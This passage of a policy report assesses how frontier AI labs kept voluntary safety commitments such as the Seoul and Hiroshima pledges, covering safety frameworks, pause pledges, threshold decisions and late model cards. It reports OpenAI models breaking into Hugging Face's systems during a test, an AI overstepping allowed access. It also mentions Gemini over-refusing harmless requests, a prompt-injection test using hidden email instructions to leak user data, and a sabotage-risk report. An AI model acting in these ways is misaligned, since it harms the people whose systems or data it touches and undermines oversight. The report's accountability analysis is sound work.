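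The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. Seven outside experts read the evidence, assigned grades from A to F using weights they chose, and explained their grades in writing. The institute averaged the grades. The index is recent enough to cover Anthropic's new policy.

| Lab | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
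|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two sources agree on the leaders and on xAI, but this is limited confirmation because the institute's four indicators closely match the four groups of criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. They disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third, and another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their scoring only the frameworks, in which Meta made firmer commitments than Google DeepMind, while the others also gave credit for things like safety research.

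An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. It came out while most of the Seoul signatories were still writing their frameworks, and included only sample grades.

### What a score of a document can show

A score can show whether a company has made a commitment that others could later hold it to, but not whether the company keeps it. A careful firm with a thin document loses points, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a firm with a detailed document and poor follow-through scores too high. The researchers also scored whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Companies behind the frontier may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to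 act on them. One such company, G42, came third with 24%, and SaferAI had helped write its framework.

The institute's grades need to be read with similar care. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, which the institute attributed largely to Chinese regulation.

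Precise promises put a company at a disadvantage, because it can visibly break them. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company with a vaguer policy would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had much effect on safety. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The extension may well have been the right decision.

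### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

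The revision also narrowed the framework. OpenAI told Britain in 2023 that the framework would cover persuasion, but METR lists only three categories for the new version: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The team for spotting new kinds of risk that the 2023 version promised is also gone.

Anthropic had a clause of this kind before OpenAI did. Its policy in force until 2026 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same abilities without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind later added a similar clause in the third version of its framework, which lets it use comparisons with competitors to justify a release.

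The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, but it lets each company set its own thresholds. A company can therefore raise its threshold after a competitor's release and still formally comply. This defeats much of the commitment's purpose, since the promise to stop was meant for times when stopping would hurt the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the careful developer loses its customers to a careless one, the public may be no safer. But if each company measures itself against the others, standards could fall across the industry, a danger Stelling and colleagues also raise. OpenAI's conditions guard against this better than the other clauses do, because they rule out matching the rival's level and require a public announcement.

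The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, but Google DeepMind and xAI did this poorly. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The third version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outside teams would test its safeguards, while the final version of August said only that the company "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

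xAI also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. In July, a month before that version appeared, it had released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on cyber tests. METR still found quantitative benchmarks in the final text. xAI broke no settled policy, since it had labelled the earlier document a draft, but thresholds give outsiders little protection if a company removes them after its model exceeds them.

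### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, drops the company's general pledge to pause training if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one list of measures the company plans to take whatever others do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take at each threshold. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally. The lists differ most on AI that could greatly speed up AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal or misuse the model, while Anthropic's own plan consists of security research projects, closer monitoring of its internal work and published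 reports.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in a field such as AI:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
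- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in the case that seems most likely, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement, Anthropic also pointed to the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at higher levels that no company could meet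 alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable states' hackers is not currently possible. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to reverse the change, and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced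 it with anything durable.

Anthropic explained its reasons at length and published a record of its changes, so it kept the Seoul promise to be open about revisions. Stelling and colleagues, who had criticised unexplained changes elsewhere, cited this one as an example of more transparent revision. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach, but it doesn't clearly let them drop the underlying commitment. Anthropic now promises to stop only in the two situations above, so its rating on the commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain moves from "kept" to "partly kept". This rating is about what Anthropic promises, and in April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

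The new policy does add some things that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and its board must approve the report if a comparison with competitors played a major part in the decision to go ahead. The company also sets public goals and assesses its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways past its biological safeguards that did at least as well as the combined efforts of all participants in its public reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals are not binding, and the company can change them.

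### When a threshold had consequences

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. It had not established that its models had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It had developed classifiers to block dangerous material, and wrote that it had done so to comply with its own policy. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, though it comes from the company itself. In the same month, Anthropic made the level 3 security standard easier to meet by amending the policy so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, the policy had exempted only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. The company called the amendment minor.

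On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much like the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

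The table of thresholds in Anthropic's February policy has none for cyberattacks, although the company's Mythos models are the ones best known for finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offers these models only to selected organisations, but not because of a cyber threshold in that table.

For most risks, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release, but at the Critical level it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model reaches this level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

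On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused all work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, told reporters that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. Axios reported that day that only a small group of testers would get the model's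 full cyber abilities. The general release began two days later.

This is the clearest case so far of a threshold affecting a frontier lab's work. OpenAI acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before its final assessment and accepted delays to its own research. It also asked government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities before release, so it did not have to rely only on its own judgement. But it decided for itself what counted as enough protection, and it did not stop developing Astra altogether.

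It is hard to separate the threshold's effect from that of an embarrassing incident. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the company's concern. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI said its new measures reflected a broader tightening, but it would probably have tightened security after such an incident under any framework.

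OpenAI tied the designation to its Preparedness Framework. The reports in Help Net Security and in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* give the same basis and do not mention Seoul. Anthropic's February announcement about its own policy does not mention Seoul either. In it, Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and with helping to inform later laws in California, New York and the EU. Seoul may still have had an indirect influence, because OpenAI has listed its framework as progress on the Seoul commitments, but the companies cited their own documents when the thresholds had consequences.

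OpenAI's framework may soon change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting it in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023. The measures it described were stricter, unlike those in Anthropic's and xAI's revisions, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. It is also unclear who will apply it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

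On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause that no threshold had triggered. The company had stopped the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that he called the training delay proactive, not a response to a particular danger, and said the company would move technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. The aim of letting safety measures keep up with development is close to that of the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the steps as voluntary action towards principles he would like to see in law.

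## Models released without the promised safety documents

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks. The best-documented accusation that a company broke these promises concerns Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published no safety document for it until 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of a breach of trust, citing the delay and undisclosed outside testing. The Seoul text supports the complaint about testing better, because it sets no date for safety documents. Google faced no penalty, but some of its later documents came out by release day.

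The promised safety documents are model cards, also called system cards, in which a company describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro led "common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google's announcement of the model did not mention safety, according to *Google breaks its promises*, an article published soon afterwards in the newsletter Transformer.

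On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. She described experimental releases as limited and meant for collecting feedback. But Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME reported that August.

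| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released the model without a safety document |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a short model card with no results for dangerous abilities |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded the card to 17 pages, with those results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | 45 | Updated the card to cover a newer version of the model |
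| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | Confirmed that AISI had tested the model |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contained little about severe risks. Google listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it had run, but gave no results from them. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

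The expanded card was more informative. Google calls its risk thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. In the version of 9 May, Google disclosed that the March model had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. In response, it was planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. People had been using the model for more than a month before Google disclosed this.

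Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He said Google might instead have finished the tests and withheld the results. Google said it had tested the model before release.

The cards do not show when Google ran its tests for dangerous abilities. In April it wrote that it had done its evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release", but it dropped those words from the equivalent sentence in the May version. It also wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Google may have relied partly on those older results at release and finished the new tests later. The change in wording could also be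 ordinary editing.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes a test in which researchers hid instructions in an email to trick the model into sending out a user's private information. The most effective attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in 63.8% of 500 scenarios. Customers did not have this result in March, when it would have helped them decide whether to let the model read their email.

### The parliamentarians' letter

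PauseAI UK, a campaign group, published the open letter on 29 August 2025, after its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. It now lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including MPs, members of the House of Lords such as the former Defence Secretary Des Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' conduct but had focused on Google DeepMind because it was nearby, in London.

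PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told Fortune that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, and that AISI had received it only after its release on 25 March.

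In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The letter, or press interest in it, seems to have led to the release of some of the information the signatories wanted.

The late access also counts against Google DeepMind's 2023 promise to give Britain "early or priority access". AISI did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro early, though it may have had priority over other testers. Google DeepMind's overall record on the promise is therefore best rated "partly kept", the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

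### What the Seoul clauses require

Three passages of the text, which AGORA reproduces, bear on the accusation:

- **Reporting:** the companies affirm a commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- **Transparency (paragraph VII):** they will "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their other safety promises, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy.
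- **Outside involvement (paragraph VIII):** they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments", academics and the public help to assess their models' risks.

The reporting clause sets no deadline, so Google did not clearly breach its wording by publishing a model card after 22 days. But a report on a model's limitations is much less useful once people have started relying on the model, so "partly kept" is a fair verdict. The White House commitments of 2023 were more specific, calling for a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

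The case is stronger on outside involvement. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background paper to the letter, calls Google's silence about government testing an explicit violation of paragraph VIII. Google did not mention outside testers in the first card. The expanded version mentioned "third party external testers" but left out their results and did not name them, so readers could not tell whether any government was among them. These omissions mattered most for chemical weapons, because Google ran no open-ended chemistry tests of its own and relied on the outside testers for that work.

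This promise was also "partly kept". In Google's defence, Paragraph VIII does not clearly require a separate account for each model, and a general description of how a company uses outside testers might satisfy it. Nor does it oblige anyone to answer journalists. But governments are the first example the paragraph gives, and Google took five months to confirm that one had been involved.

PauseAI also argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, which requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. There is no way to check whether Google did enough before 25 March.

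The clauses also leave open whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment, a term that the commitments never define. It is hard to accept that a model open to hundreds of millions of people has not been deployed, though Google could argue that deployment begins with the production version. The label did not mark a technical difference either. In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the experimental model of 25 March. Google therefore did not have to change the model before publishing the April card, and could have published it in March if the results were ready.

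The Seoul commitments don't require companies to let governments test their models, since the words "if at all" let a company involve no outsiders. Google would have kept its commitments even if it had never given AISI the model, as long as it explained this. The demand for exact testing dates also goes beyond the text.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

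The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so OpenAI's reading is reasonable, and this report does not judge whether releasing GPT-4.1 broke them. But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose published safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a new report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A company can therefore improve a widely used model without reporting on its safety, as long as it also sells a more capable one.

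OpenAI had a weaker excuse for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. It published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay for which critics attacked Google. Like Google, OpenAI insisted that it had done rigorous testing.

The case against xAI is more serious because Grok 4, released in July 2025, was its flagship model. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had not published a safety report for it, and gave no explanation from the company. TIME's report may have been slightly out of date, since xAI appears to have dated a model card for Grok 4 to 20 August. If so, the card was weeks late and xAI's reporting promise was "partly kept". Otherwise, xAI had not kept it by the end of August.

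### Model cards for later releases

Google's later model cards seem to have come out faster. Google DeepMind's running list, *Model cards*, shows when each card was last updated. A card last updated on the day its model was released was public by that day, but a card with a later date may also have been available from the start.

The best evidence concerns Google's smaller Flash models. The list dates the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash 2 September 2026, and *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) gives the same date for the model's release. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the last of the four. The card for the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is dated exactly 106 days earlier, matching the period in the title, which suggests that Google had that card ready on release day too.

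The record is less clear for the larger models, which matter more for severe risks. The list gives 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, the month of its release, and 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 4 Argon it gives 13 October 2026, about two weeks after Google announced the model. This doesn't show that the card was late, because a listed date can be later than a model's first card. The list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card appeared in April.

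Other labs had already published safety documents on the day of release, including OpenAI with GPT-5 in August 2025. Google's improvement may be partly due to the criticism, but it could equally reflect a return to normal practice after a rushed launch. Google also gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, but not to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The letter's demands have had more success as practice than as rules. In describing its launch reviews, Google (2026) wrote that it evaluates risks before launching a model and publishes model cards, but it did not commit to publishing the cards at launch. The AI Agent Index, hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that Google mentioned external raters attacking the Gemini app but did not name them.

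### Who could have acted

The complaints came from journalists, researchers, campaigners and individual legislators, none of whom could order Google to publish anything. The British government was better placed to press Google, because it had helped to announce the commitments and was in regular contact with the company.

In June and July 2025 members of Parliament asked ministers whether they would talk to Google about its compliance, and how they assessed that compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both questions. She expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and said that AISI had continuing discussions with developers about their frameworks (Clark (2025), in *Google*). She did not assess Gemini 2.5 Pro, but welcomed a framework Google had recently published and the company's plans to publish safety cases, which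 are structured arguments that a system is safe.

Britain may have raised the matter privately, but it could not threaten a penalty. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary that year, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to align better with the Trump administration. Google is based in the United States, where that administration had rescinded an earlier executive order on AI and favoured lighter rules.

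In the UK government's 2024 announcement of the commitments, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said they would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". More than two years later, on 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

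## The Hiroshima Process reports

In the Hiroshima reports, companies answer a standard list of questions about how they manage the risks of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers on its website. Thirteen companies pledged in February 2025 to file a report. Twelve had done so by 23 April, and Amazon followed in October. Meta and xAI neither pledged nor filed. The reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly repeat what the companies had published elsewhere. Nobody checks whether the answers are true.

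### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 at their summit in Japan, which held the presidency that year, and the code of conduct followed in October. Under its eleven actions, developers should look for risks and reduce them before releasing a model. After release, they should watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their policies for managing risk. The remaining actions cover security, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on global problems, technical standards, and safeguards for the data that goes into a model.

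The code had no signatories, so nobody could tell which companies were following it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento gave the OECD the job of finding mechanisms to monitor the code's voluntary application, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD drafted a questionnaire, and 20 organisations in ten countries tested it between July and September, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Companies also helped shape the questions. The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) from Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, describes the work as "informed by leading AI developers".

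The final version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* opened on 7 February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | One thing companies must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test whether a model is ready to leave development |
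| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they protect unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | What they publish about their systems' abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How they train staff in their risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether they mark AI-generated content |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What they spend effort on, from security to bias |
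| Human and global interests | 4 | How they support digital literacy |

All but one of the questions invite a written answer of any length. The OECD asked companies whether they publish test results, but not for the results themselves. It also did not ask at what level of risk a company would stop developing a model, which was the central point of the Seoul commitments. Whoever submits the form ticks a box to confirm that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

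### Who reported, and when

The OECD's launch announcement named the thirteen companies that had pledged to complete the questionnaire. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). No company from Britain, Canada or South Korea was on the list.

The OECD lists every report with its publication date. Seven of the thirteen pledged reports were public by the deadline of 15 April 2025, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic published within ten minutes of each other that evening. Five more, including Google's, appeared one to eight days later. These are dates of publication, not submission, and they are not exact. An earlier copy of Google's report is dated 22 April, while the OECD's current website gives 18 April. The OECD may have caused a delay of a few days, so this report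 treats all five companies as having met the deadline. Amazon's report appeared on 31 October, six and a half months after the deadline.

| Company | Pledged in February 2025 | First report published | Pledged again in May 2026 | Report in 2026 | Verdict on the 2025 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Not listed | Yes | Kept |
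| Microsoft | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Google | Yes | 18 April 2025 | Unclear | Probably | Kept |
| Amazon | Yes | 31 October 2025 | Yes | None by 30 November | Partly kept |
| Mistral | No | None | Yes | None by 30 November | No pledge made |
| Meta | No | None | Not listed | None | No pledge made |
| xAI | No | None | Not listed | None | No pledge made |

This is a better record than the one on safety frameworks, since seven of the 20 Seoul signatories published none that qualified. But the Hiroshima pledge was also easier to keep, because a company could meet it by truthfully describing what it already did, even if that was very little.

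The number of reporting organisations grew slowly after the first wave. The OECD announced 19 reports in the spring of 2025, and a twentieth, from TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, followed in late May. Five more brought the total to 25 by the end of December, and it was still 25 on 4 May 2026, by CAIDP's count. The reporting organisations included a South Korean preparatory school, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees and several telephone companies, and most do not build frontier models.

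The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year. By 30 November 2026 its list held 35 reports for that year, and at least 15 of the 25 first-round reporters had filed again. Google was probably a sixteenth, because the copy of the list from that day shows no name beside its 2025 report or beside one American entry for 2026. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not filed again.

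Pledges for the second round have a weaker record. Of the more than 50 organisations that promised in May 2026 to use the new questionnaire, only about 20 had a report listed six months later. Amazon and Mistral are among those missing. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so neither has broken its pledge yet, but both missed the OECD's suggested date of 1 September.

Most of the 2026 reports are dated 2 October, so the dates do not show who filed on time. The list also gives a quarter for each report, which suggests that Anthropic filed between April and June, and OpenAI and Microsoft between July and September. Cohere filed for the first time. Of the five frontier labs, the same three took part as in 2025, although the total number of reports rose.

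### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote

In a fairly representative question on testing, the OECD asked organisations to describe how they evaluate a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company uses both people and automated systems to attack its models before release. Before launching GPT-4o, for example, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also mentions tests by the British and American institutes and by two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, and links to the findings. It does not say what findings would have led it to keep GPT-4o in development.

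Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Google's report of the same title (2025) is more detailed than Anthropic's but has fewer figures than OpenAI's. Google says its evaluations look mainly for known risks while its red teams also look for unknown ones, and it describes the teams that do each kind of work.

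The three reports mostly describe material the companies had already published. The right-hand column below lists statements for which the company cited no earlier document, though some may have appeared elsewhere.

| Company | Repeated from published material | Apparently written for the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework levels, figures from system cards, blog posts on security | How it sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable; its insider-threat team; when it publishes a system card |
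| Anthropic | 32 of 39 answers only point to its own web pages | All staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy on joining; every model release comes with a system card or an addendum to one |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, AI Principles, security framework | How it phases releases; how much time outside groups spent testing Gemini 1.5 |

A few of these statements are useful because outsiders can check them against what the company did. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" publishes system cards for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. Its decision that month not to publish one for GPT-4.1 fits this rule, which gives the company a good deal of discretion. Anthropic's rule is stricter, with a card or an addendum for each release.

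OpenAI's report also dates the company's voluntary agreement with the British institute to August 2024, the same month as its American one.

Other answers were outdated or irrelevant when they appeared. OpenAI described scoring models for the risk that remains after safeguards, and listed model autonomy among the dangers it tests for. Both come from the 2023 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which it replaced that April. Google's report came out two days after the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its example in the answer on independent experts was Gemini 1.5, a model from the year before. Google said the testers included "a government body" but did not name it. Some groups had worked on the tests full time and others for a day or two a week.

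Google could have used its Hiroshima Process report to explain how governments help to assess its models, as it had agreed to do in Seoul, but it did so only in part. The process did not require more. The OECD had asked whether and how outside experts were involved, and Google's reply reasonably answered that question.

### What two assessments found

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, OECD, September 2025) compares the practices described in the first 20 reports, section by section. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, and developers of highly capable models had thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Firms that sold to consumers published model cards, whereas firms that sold to other businesses mostly put the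 information in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks.

These findings are self-reported. They are useful as a survey of what companies consider normal, but they can't show how common a practice is, because the organisations volunteered and nobody checked their answers.

The OECD also reported that several participants found filling in the form had clarified responsibilities within their organisations and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications repeats the claim on its page about the process. It is plausible, since someone has to collect 39 answers from departments that may seldom talk to each other. But it comes from the participants, the OECD does not attribute it to any frontier lab, and better coordination does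 not necessarily make a model safer.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint assessment by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drew on the 24 reports public by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed the process, taken part in it or observed it from outside. The researchers wanted to hear from organisations that had not reported, because earlier studies had spoken only to those that had.

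Their main criticism is that the reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as users of other firms' AI, and the rest combined these or took another approach. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues counted 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and ten for Anthropic. Comparing these large labs' reports would mostly show differences in writing style, not in how thoroughly the labs test.

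The questions are partly at fault, because many asked whether an organisation does something, which invites a general yes. Most organisations did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey reached a similar view of the OECD's analysis, attributing the wide variation partly to the unstructured form, and also noted how often companies cited EU law.

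Bogen and colleagues also found that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which could most easily have given detailed answers, sometimes gave the least detail. These companies tended to refer readers to documents on their own websites. This saves them from writing the same thing for several governments, but they can later change the pages. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy ten months after filing a report that relied on it, so someone who follows the references today may find a different promise from the one Anthropic was describing. The report then no longer records Anthropic's practice in April 2025, and recording a company's practice at the time is the main purpose of a yearly report.

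Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire, fewer than half had filed a report. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

### The streamlined version of 2026

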